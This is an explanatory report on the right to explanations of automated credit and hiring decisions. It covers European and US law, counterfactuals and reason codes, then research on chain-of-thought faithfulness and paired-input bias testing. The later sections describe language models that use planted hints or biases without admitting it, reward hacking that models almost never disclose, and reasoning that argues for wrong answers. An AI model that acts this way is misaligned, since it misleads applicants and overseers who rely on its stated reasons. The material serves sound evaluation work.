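In Germany, OQ's dispute with SCHUFA returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled in late 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that she had applied for €5,000 from a lender that used a SCHUFA score built for its own, riskier loan business. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, which the lender classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of payment problems. SCHUFA told her that borrowers of this kind default more often, but not why she in particular had scored badly.

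According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must now list the factors in order of their influence, explain why they predict default and describe how changes in her data would have altered the score. It may keep its formula secret. The court saw no good reason for further secrecy because SCHUFA had already announced a new score with twelve criteria and published points, which customers can add up themselves. For the old score, the ranking of factors will depend on the reference group SCHUFA chooses. IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, reports that the court let the data protection authority choose the means of enforcement.

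Other German rulings differ in how much explanation they require. Gesetze Bayern (2025), a database of Bavarian law, summarises an April 2025 judgment in which the regional court in Bayreuth required an agency to explain which inputs affected a score, how, and with what weight. According to the summary, a person can also claim damages for feeling powerless because of opaque processing.

The right to an explanation applies only when there is a decision to explain. In a case from 2019, a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score, and a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by instalments or invoice. The lower court ordered the credit agency to explain the logic without establishing whether he had been refused anything. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, overturned that judgment in June 2026. It held that the right requires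 a specific automated decision with a legal or similarly serious effect on him, and that the possibility of one is not enough. This could be a serious obstacle for customers, because someone who never sees the option to pay later may not know that their score is the reason.

German courts also have to consider how much a decision depended on a score when people try to stop the scoring itself. The higher regional court in Munich, OLG München (2025), rejected a claim against automated scoring from a person who had not shown that a decision depended decisively on the score. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the regional court in Bamberg was more generous. It inferred the score's importance from banks' letters and from the fact that companies pay for scores, and it did not require the score to be the only reason for a refusal.

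A second Austrian ruling from the same day in June 2026 concerned the economic statistics that an agency uses to calculate credit scores. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that these statistics are not personal data because they do not describe a particular person, so the general right to a copy of one's data does not cover them. The court left open whether an agency must disclose them when it explains the logic of a decision. An applicant can therefore receive every fact on file about herself but not the statistics used to calculate her low score.

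### Counterfactual explanations

The CJEU suggested that one way to explain a credit score might be enough, namely telling the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it to help people understand an automated decision, contest it and see what they could change, without making the company reveal its model.

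To find a counterfactual, software looks for the smallest change to the applicant's file that produces the desired score:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here *x* is the applicant's real file, *x′* an altered copy, *f* the model and *y′* the score she needs. The first term penalises altered files whose score misses the target. The second, *d*, measures how far the altered file is from the real one. λ sets the balance between them. The software starts with a value of λ, finds the best altered file, and repeats the search with a larger λ until the score is close enough to the target. For *d*, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by the amount that input typically varies, then add up the results, so that a euro of income doesn't count as much as a year of employment.

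Suppose a lender gives an applicant one point for every €100 of monthly income, subtracts five points for a missed payment in the past year, and requires 40 points. An applicant earns €4,000 and has missed one payment, so she has 35 points. Two explanations are correct:

- With an income of €4,500, she would have got the loan.
- Without the missed payment, she would have got the loan.

Which counterfactual the software returns depends on how the lender measures distance. If €1,000 of income and a missed payment each count as a distance of 1, the extra €500 is a distance of 0.5, and the software returns the higher income. If €1,000 counts as 3, the same €500 is a distance of 1.5, and the software returns the missed payment instead, even though the model and the applicant haven't changed. The lender can also rule out certain changes, such as to age, or report several counterfactuals. Wachter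 and colleagues favour giving people more than one.

Neither answer is much use as advice. The applicant cannot undo a missed payment, although the penalty will lapse after a year, and most employees cannot raise their income by €500 at will. The formula does not account for what people can do or for side effects. If she changed jobs to earn more, a lender that also scored time in employment might take away the points she had gained.

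The first answer also leaves out the missed payment, which most people would call the cause of the refusal, since everyone with her income and a clean record gets the loan. It is still true that the model would have approved her with an income of €4,500, so a lender could tell her that without mentioning the missed payment. If the payment was recorded as missed in error, she would never learn that there was something to dispute.

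A counterfactual can also omit part of the cause when a refusal depends on a combination of factors. In the invented lending model from the discussion of feature attributions, high debt or a short credit history alone raised the risk of default to 15%, but together they raised it to 40%. If the lender refuses anyone above 20%, removing either problem would have been enough to avoid refusal. Each counterfactual is correct, but either one alone omits that the refusal required both problems, which makes it incomplete by the standard of Barez and colleagues.

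Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered file, which is an advantage over feature attributions. Counterfactuals also show directly what the model would do if an input changed, which attributions cannot do reliably.

### Reason codes in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It cannot simply say that she failed to reach the required score or to meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

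In a points-based system, the lender calculates how many points the applicant lost on each factor relative to a comparison group. It ranks the factors by points lost, matches the top ones to standard phrases such as "too much debt for income", and prints those phrases, called reason codes, in the refusal letter. With a more complex model, the lender can rank feature attributions instead of lost points.

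Under the commentary, a lender may compare the applicant with either of two groups: applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or all applicants. It may also use other methods that give substantially similar results. The two groups can produce different main reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for her level of debt and 12 for the length of her credit history. If people who just passed average 18 and 15, she is 8 points below them on debt and 3 on history, so her main reason is debt. If all applicants average 20 and 26, she is 10 points below them on debt and 14 on history, so her main reason is a short history. The lender may give either reason. When a model has dozens of factors, the choice of group can also determine which ones the lender lists.

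Regulation B nevertheless comes closer than most laws to requiring a faithful explanation. Under the commentary, the stated reasons must relate to factors that the system scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. This puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility, because the lender must tell an applicant if the age of her car counted against her, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. It can state only "length of residence" and leave the applicant to guess whether hers was too short.

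*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), a study by the non-profit research centre FinRegLab and researchers from Stanford, tested whether explanation tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones, could identify factors that drove the predictions of consumer lending models. Some did so reliably, even for complex models. No tool was best on every test, and the results depended on how people chose and used the tools. A lender therefore cannot assume that a tool that performed well on another lender's model will be accurate on its own.

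In a 2022 circular on complex models, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, wrote that a lender cannot excuse vague reasons by saying that its algorithm is too complicated to understand. In a second circular in 2023, it added that lenders may not tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form if that item does not reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too general.

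The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the current status of either circular before citing it. A withdrawal would remove the bureau's interpretation, but the act and Regulation B would still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons. A lender that bought an opaque model assuming this duty had lapsed would take a considerable legal risk.

### Newer rights in Europe and California

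Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in the act, including those used for credit scoring, recruitment, staff management and pricing life and health insurance. If a decision has legal or similarly serious effects, and the person affected believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

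Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes beyond Article 22 of the GDPR mainly because it also covers decisions that are not solely automated. A bank whose loan officers really weigh a score against other evidence might fall outside Article 22 but within Article 86. The duty to explain also falls on the organisation that used the system, so that organisation has less room to refer the applicant to the vendor.

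The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 concerns the listed uses, so December 2027 is the date for lenders and employers to plan for. The article depends on a system counting as high-risk, and the rules for deciding that are among those postponed, though some might argue that it applies earlier because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. Data Protection Report notes that a national court has already asked the CJEU about a similar right to an explanation under the AI Act.

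California's privacy agency has issued rules on businesses' use of technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions. These include decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the provisions on this technology. A business must notify people before using it, let them opt out in many cases, and on request explain the technology's logic and how the business used the output in the decision about them, though it can withhold trade secrets. The state's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers, so the rules will probably matter more to job applicants than to borrowers.

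Separate California rules on employment discrimination have applied to automated systems since 1 October 2025. They require employers to keep the related records for four years but do not give applicants a general right to an explanation.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract under Article 22 even if a human could have made it. This would help firms like the Austrian energy supplier, which had argued that nobody could assess 10,000 applications a month by hand. The proposal is separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's duties. In its *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), the Datenschutzbehörde expected negotiations to last at least two to three years, and PPC Land still described the GDPR changes as a proposal after the Austrian rulings of June 2026.

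### Checking whether the stated reasons are true

An applicant who is given a specific reason can dispute a wrong entry, send in missing evidence or argue that a factor should not count. But she still has to trust the company that the reason affected her score. The court in Vienna saw this problem in CK's case and appointed an expert to say what CK would need. The expert asked for her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. With that list, CK could have checked whether the agency's account of its method matched the scores it gave other people.

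The CJEU did not adopt this list as the minimum. It required a truthful explanation but left authorities and courts to check protected material. They can see the company's secrets and other people's data, and may release some of this information to the applicant. Data protection authorities can demand any information they need for these checks. An applicant who suspects that an explanation is false therefore has to persuade one of them to investigate.

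Some courts give her little help. Under another 2025 decision summarised by Gesetze Bayern, a company fulfils a request for access to data once it has provided information it declares complete. CK had grounds for suspicion because she was refused over €10 a month despite a very good credit rating, but someone who receives a plausible list of reasons for a refusal has no such clue.

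## Chain of thought: the causes that written reasoning leaves out

When a lender uses a language model to assess applications, the model writes out its reasoning before giving each decision. Sometimes that reasoning leads to the decision, as the order suggests, but the decision can also depend on something in the applicant's file that the reasoning leaves out. A reader cannot tell which happened from the text alone.

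### How a model writes its reasoning and its answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes all the text so far and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model produces its chain of thought in this way, one token after another, and then its answer. With *x* for the prompt, *c* for the chain of thought, *y* for the answer and *M* for the model's probabilities:

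$$c \sim M(\cdot \mid x), \qquad y \sim M(\cdot \mid x, c)$$

The second expression contains *x* as well as *c*. When the model computes its answer, it can use both the reasoning it has just written and the whole original prompt.

Suppose again that an application file contains a branch manager's note, "probably a decline". The note can affect the verdict through the written reasoning, if the model writes that the manager expects a refusal and takes this into account. Or the model may write only about debt and income, while the note directly raises the probability of the word "refuse" when the model reaches its verdict.

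Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call the direct route a shortcut and require a chain of thought to be sufficient, complete and necessary. It is sufficient if someone who sees only the reasoning can predict the answer. It is complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the reasoning is known (*I(P; A | C)* ≈ 0). It is necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer. A paragraph about debt could be sufficient, because any reader would predict a refusal from it, but unnecessary, if the model would have refused without it.

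Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought, and their usual training does little to prevent the shortcut. The model writes its reasoning and an answer to a problem, a program checks the answer, and software adjusts the model to make successful outputs more likely. If the program checks only the answer, the model gets the same reward whether its reasoning includes or omits the causes of that answer. In one of Jia and colleagues' training tasks, each arithmetic problem comes with a professor's guess that is right 75% of the time, so copying the guess earns the reward that often, whatever the model writes beforehand. In another task, the model has to repair faulty code but can pass the tests by listing the expected outputs, while its reasoning describes a search for the bug.

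Jia and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut without changing the reward. One of their methods blocks the part of the learning signal that runs directly from the prompt to the answer, so training mainly strengthens the route through the written reasoning. In models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, their methods made such shortcuts more visible in the reasoning.

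Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning also leaves things out because these models are built to run many computations at the same time. Given 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the result as a fact, recognise 24 from the eight times table and compute the division all at once, then write out only a single calculation. The evidence for this comes mostly from smaller models.

### The hint test

Nobody can see from a finished text whether the manager's note bypassed it, so researchers plant a note of their own and look for it in the reasoning. The hint test has four steps:

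1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of answers changed to the hinted option for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If 300 out of 1,000 answers change this way and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 90 of them, the disclosure rate is 30%. The other 700 questions do not count, so a model that rarely follows hints can still have a low disclosure rate. A few of the 300 answers may have changed by chance, but the hint is the most likely cause in most cases because nothing else in the question changed.

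The test goes back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues gave models biased prompts. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that in one version of the prompts, option (a) was always the correct answer. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options. When the pattern led to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

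Those models did not have the training in long reasoning that became common from late 2024. Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on two models that did, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used six types of hint:

- an expert's opinion
- an answer the model had supposedly given before
- a visual pattern
- an answer hidden in the question's metadata
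- a clue about how the grading worked
- an answer from unauthorised access to a system

Averaged over all hint types, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and R1 in 39%. For the more troubling hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

The chains of thought that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not seem to explain the omission. The models also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions, which is a problem for a company that wants explanations mainly for its difficult cases.

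Chen and colleagues then tested whether more training would increase disclosure. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also disclose more in it. Disclosure rose at first, by a relative 63% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

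The lowest figures came from an experiment on reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. On a medical question about cancer risk, for example, a model argued at length for the wrong option without mentioning the hint that favoured it. A company that trains a support model to maximise closed tickets could face a similar problem if the model closes unsolved cases and describes them as solved.

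Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the set-up was contrived. The questions were multiple-choice and may have been too easy to require written reasoning. The two models are from early 2025, so 25% and 39% are poor estimates for the products that companies buy today.

### Disclosure in newer models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from nine developers and answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of the six types of hint. On average, hints moved between 20% and 45% of a model's answers to the hinted option. Young scored 10,276 such cases and found an overall disclosure rate of 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used explained very little of the difference.

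R1's rate of acknowledging hints was 39% in Chen's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young gives three possible reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first study, and the scoring differed. His hint about unauthorised access, for example, included an instruction to use the information, and a model is more likely to mention an instruction than a stray remark. The two percentages are therefore not evidence that R1 became more likely to acknowledge hints.

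The scoring method alone can change a result a great deal. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in different ways. One method used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. Another accepted any text containing a telling phrase, such as "the professor suggested", and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

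| Hint | What the model read | Disclosure, Claude as judge | Disclosure, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | It had chosen this option in a previous conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading system | The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
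| Unauthorised access | The option comes from a database entered without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The table omits the sixth hint, which put the target option first, because it contains no text that a judge could look for.

The two methods' disclosure rates differ by 43 percentage points when the hint is the professor's opinion. A model may write that the professor favours B and then argue for B on other grounds. The two-stage procedure counts that as disclosure, but Claude often decided that the reasoning did not rest on the professor's opinion. The ranking of models also depends on the method. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B is first of the 12 under the two-stage procedure and seventh with Claude as judge, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either result. Young also gives an overall rate of 74.4% for the phrase search alone, but the paper's figures by hint type imply about 82%, so the overall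 rate is best not relied on.

*Lie to Me* also compares the chain of thought with the final answer text, which may be all that a customer sees. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select exactly one option, so a single letter was enough. Either way, a company that stores only the answers would lose most of the evidence that a hint played a part.

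Other results vary just as widely. Jia and colleagues gave two open-weight models GPQA questions with hints and had four language models judge the reasoning. When its answer had changed, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did so in 54.3%. In a study of 445 logic puzzles that Young cites, R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A buyer cannot assume that any of these rates holds for another model or another kind of influence. Neither Young nor Jia and colleagues tested the closed models that many companies use.

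### Changing the reasoning to see whether the answer follows

A hint test can only find the factor that the researcher planted. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead altered the model's written reasoning. If the answer stays the same after the text has changed, the model probably did not need the text to reach it.

The researchers tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. A typical chain had four sentences. In the first experiment, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. On three sets of school science questions, the model's answer after the complete reasoning differed from its answer without any reasoning less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the two answers differed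 more than 60% of the time.

In the second experiment, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. One problem said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The correct result is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and changed its answer to 4.67%. The results across all the tasks were much like those of the first experiment, in that answers depended on the written reasoning most for the algebra problems and least for the easy science questions.

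In a further experiment, replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so having more tokens to compute with did not help the model by itself. In another, rewording the reasoning left performance about the same, so the exact phrasing probably did not carry a hidden code.

Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. Later work does not support this as a general rule. Young found no clear link between size and faithfulness, and *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models' reasoning was more faithful within families of models. Wang, Wang and colleagues removed internal concepts that a model used both with and without written reasoning, and measured how much the probability of its answer fell. Some concepts that mattered for the answer did not appear in the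 written reasoning.

The results of these experiments can be ambiguous whether or not the model's answer changes. When its reasoning is cut off or given someone else's mistake, the model is working from text it would be unlikely to write. Barez and colleagues point out that its answer may then change because the input is strange rather than because the missing step mattered. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may still be faithful, because Lanham and colleagues note that this is possible even when the conclusion was already fixed, as when someone correctly reports afterwards how they arrived at a view.

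### An omission or a false account?

The main objection to the hint test is that it may overstate how unfaithful written reasoning is. When a hint gives away the answer, the model can easily use it without writing anything, since it only has to copy a letter. Its failure to mention the hint may be weak evidence about decisions that take several steps. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, add that a text can leave out a cause and still describe the rest of the process correctly. They call this incompleteness and argue that researchers confuse it with unfaithfulness.

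One study reproduced the usual result across three small models, three sets of questions and three types of hint: when a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. In one of the further tests on these cases, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and up to 60% in one. So some of the chains of thought that omitted the hint did affect the answer.

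Next they asked the same questions repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's gemma-3-4b had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while two Meta models stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares, repetition barely raised the three small models' chances of mentioning it. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the hint had shaped the reasoning all along and that a single short text did not always mention it.

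That inference is weak. If a model mentions a hint at random in one run out of ten, the chance of at least one mention in 16 runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If it does so in one run out of a thousand, the chance is under 2%, and the curve looks flat. The difference between steep and flat curves could therefore reflect only how often a model mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava concede that repeated sampling cannot answer the question for an individual case. A refused applicant also normally gets an explanation from one run.

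Their third experiment is more convincing. It separates the effect of a hint into a part that bypasses the reasoning and a part that runs through it:

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Here *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, *x* is the original question and *c* is the reasoning the model wrote for it. *x*ₕ is the question with the hint, and *c*ₕ is the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint. To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep the original reasoning, *c*. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the hint out but replace *c* with *c*ₕ.

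In the lending example, suppose the model has a 20% probability of refusing the loan without the manager's note. If it sees the note but keeps the reasoning it wrote without the note, the probability rises to 50%, a direct effect of 30 percentage points. If the note is removed but the model is given the reasoning it wrote after reading it, the probability is 45%, an indirect effect of 25 points. That reasoning may never mention the manager, and might instead emphasize the debt and leave out the applicant's savings.

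Zaman and Srivastava found such indirect effects for the professor's opinion in all three small models. They analyzed only reasoning that did not mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for the metadata hint, but smaller for the black squares. Results for larger models were mixed. In Qwen-3-32B, the reasoning written when the metadata hint was present made the hinted answer less likely.

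Zaman and Srivastava thus refute the claim that reasoning has no effect on the answer if it omits a hint. But text can transmit an influence without disclosing it. The slanted paragraph about debt might meet Jia and colleagues' test of completeness, because the note would not help predict the decision once the paragraph is known. It would still fail the standard of Barez and colleagues, which requires an explanation to include every critical cause. Even if every sentence in the paragraph were true, it would not tell a credit manager whether staff notes affect decisions, and for that purpose an omission can do as much harm as a false statement.

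The objection does limit what a low disclosure rate can prove. Such a rate shows that a model often fails to mention one known influence, but not that the rest of its reasoning is invented. A high rate does not guarantee a faithful explanation either, since the other steps may be irrelevant and other causes may be missing. Zaman and Srivastava's measurements also call for some caution, because the language model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint found only 31% of the mentions that the researchers had identified by hand, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The researchers repeated two of their tests on texts that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

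### Which steps moved the answer

Someone who reviews a long chain of thought would like to know which of its steps decided the case. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure this without planting hints or editing the text. They stop the reasoning just before a step, let the model finish it 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. Then they do the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's importance, which they call its advantage:

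$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

*V(s)* is the chance of reaching the original answer from the text so far, and *Q(s,a)* is the chance after adding step *a*. If 26 of 50 runs continued from the text before a step end in a refusal, and 47 of 50 do when continued from the text after it, the step raises the probability of refusal from 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues found a change of that size in a model's solution to a geometry problem. The solution included a remark about a possible mistake in setting up the problem and, later, one about a possible mistake in the coordinates of a point. The two remarks look almost equally important on the page, but the first left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged, while the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

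They then tested whether language models could pick out the important steps by reading. A step counted as important if it very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps in the main test met this standard. The models did better than chance, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. But the best, Qwen3.6-27B, reached only a ninth of the achievable score on problems like those in the main dataset and a sixth on a separate set. The achievable score is below 100% because the measurements of importance are estimates from 50 runs.

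Training the judges on examples helped, mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges rated most important in these solutions, 55 to 60% were right choices, compared with only 8 to 16% in solutions with a correct answer. Wrong solutions may have been easier to judge partly because the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer. In those cases, the model had apparently produced the wrong result at the end instead of reaching it through the earlier steps.

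A step with no measured importance can still be needed for the argument. In a logic problem that the model solves every time, each intermediate result is required, but none changes the chance of success, because the model would have produced it anyway. Du and colleagues' measure identifies where the outcome was still uncertain and what decided it, and a routine loan application may have no such point.

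They also tested their method on Qwen3-1.7B with 100 stories whose authors most readers thought were in the wrong, adding a cue that suggested the opposite. The cue raised the share of responses that agreed with it from 37% to 95%, and lowered the share that contained at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. With the cue in the prompt, the result was usually settled before the reasoning began. This does not establish that the cue bypassed the written reasoning, since it could have slanted every version of the reasoning in the same direction. But a reviewer would usually have found no sentence that decided the case, even among those that mentioned the cue.

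Du and colleagues studied small models, mostly on mathematics, so the exact figures may not apply to a commercial system that reads loan files. The method also takes a lot of computation. The geometry solution had more than 300 steps, which at 50 runs per step means over 15,000 completions for one answer. A company could do this for a disputed decision or a small sample, but hardly for every case.

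### How often researchers treat the text as a true account

Many AI researchers ignore these problems when they build on chain of thought. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 that mention the technique in their abstracts. They had a language model, GPT-4o, sort the papers by how much each relied on written reasoning as an explanation. In 21.7%, a central claim depended on the chain of thought being a true account of how the model worked. This group includes papers that diagnose a model's errors by reading its reasoning, and a smaller number (3.1% of the total) that use the reasoning for human oversight or to argue that a system is safe to use. Another 15.2% presented the reasoning to people as an explanation but did not base their main results on it.

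GPT-4o received only excerpts of the papers, up to 12,000 characters long and chosen partly by searching for words such as "interpretability". Papers without any such words were automatically counted as making no claim. The overall percentage is therefore an estimate. Barez and colleagues added checks, some by hand, for medicine, autonomous robots, and law and finance. The share was 40% in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and 38% for autonomous robots (14 of 37).

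For law and finance it was 23%, but that is 3 papers out of 13, so one paper more or less would change the share by almost eight percentage points. The sample is too small to show whether researchers in these fields are more or less careful than others. It also covers only published research, so it does not measure how many banks or law firms rely on such explanations in practice.

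## Testing a system by changing one fact in the input

A paired-input test compares a system's decisions on two versions of a case that differ in one fact. If a lender's system approves an application but refuses the same application with spelling mistakes added, the spelling may have affected the decision, whatever explanation came with it. The buyer only has to submit cases and record the results, so the test works on both scoring models and language models, even if the vendor keeps the model secret.

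Economists developed the method to study employers. As Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and candidates with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Software is easier to test than employers, because a company can submit thousands of pairs of inputs and earlier requests don't affect later ones.

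### Running the test

1. Choose a fact whose influence matters, such as the applicant's gender or the quality of her writing.
2. Write two versions of each case that differ only in that fact. Include many borderline cases, because an application that the system would approve or refuse anyway cannot reveal a small influence.
3. Submit every version separately, with the instructions and settings that the company uses in practice.
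4. Count the pairs in which the decision flips, separately for each direction.
5. Read the stated reasons in the flipped pairs and check whether they cite the fact.

Suppose a lender runs 1,000 loan applications through the system twice, once without spelling mistakes and once with several. The system approves 60 applicants only when the spelling is correct and 30 only when it contains mistakes, and makes the same decision both times for the other 910. Correct spelling has therefore raised the approval rate by 3 percentage points.

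McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the difference. If spelling had no effect, flips in the two directions would be equally likely, like heads and tails, and the 90 flips would split about 45 to 45. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the test statistic is:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-30)^2}{60+30} = \frac{900}{90} = 10$$

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about twice in 1,000 tests (p ≈ 0.002). With only 200 pairs and the same proportions (12 flips against 6), the statistic would be 36/18 = 2, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 16% of the time.

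The reasoning cites the spelling in 9 of the 90 flipped pairs, or 10%. It did not necessarily leave out the cause in the other 81, because a language model's random choice of words can also flip a decision between two runs on the same file. If this noise caused 30 flips in each direction, spelling caused only the other 30, and the reasoning may have cited it in almost a third of those. Submitting version A twice would show how many flips noise produces by itself.

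Counting changed decisions can also miss an influence too weak to change many of them. In simulated credit underwriting, *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) found that signs of a prestigious education changed applicants' scores but had little effect on approvals. A buyer whose system returns a score should compare scores as well as decisions.

### Influences that the reasoning rarely cites

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the whole procedure, including the choice of facts. The hint test uses an artificial cue, whereas their software tests facts that real applications might contain. They call a fact an "unverbalized bias" if it shifts a model's decisions but seldom appears as a justification in the written reasoning. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, fair or unfair, such as a preference for fluent Spanish, which may be reasonable for one job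 and irrelevant to another.

The software sorts the applications into ten groups and shows three from each to a language model, which proposes facts that might affect a decision. A second model writes two versions of each application, one with the fact and one without it. A third discards a fact if the edits also changed something else that could matter. The software then drops any fact that the tested model already cites in more than 30% of its ordinary responses. It runs 200 pairs for each remaining fact and doubles the sample at each further stage. During this process, it drops facts that have little chance of reaching statistical significance, and those that the model cites in its reasoning in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

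At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about five in every hundred irrelevant facts would seem to matter by chance. The researchers therefore divided 0.05 by the number of facts tested, a method called the Bonferroni correction. With 100 facts, the threshold is 0.0005. The lender's result for spelling (p ≈ 0.002) would be significant if spelling were the only fact tested, but not if it were one of 100.

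Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on three tasks, using 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The software reported 52 influences, each based on 766 to 2,500 pairs. These influences changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. Several of the 52 are different ways of testing the same thing, such as changing a first name or a pronoun.

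| Task and model | Version that did better | Effect in points | How often the reasoning cited the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
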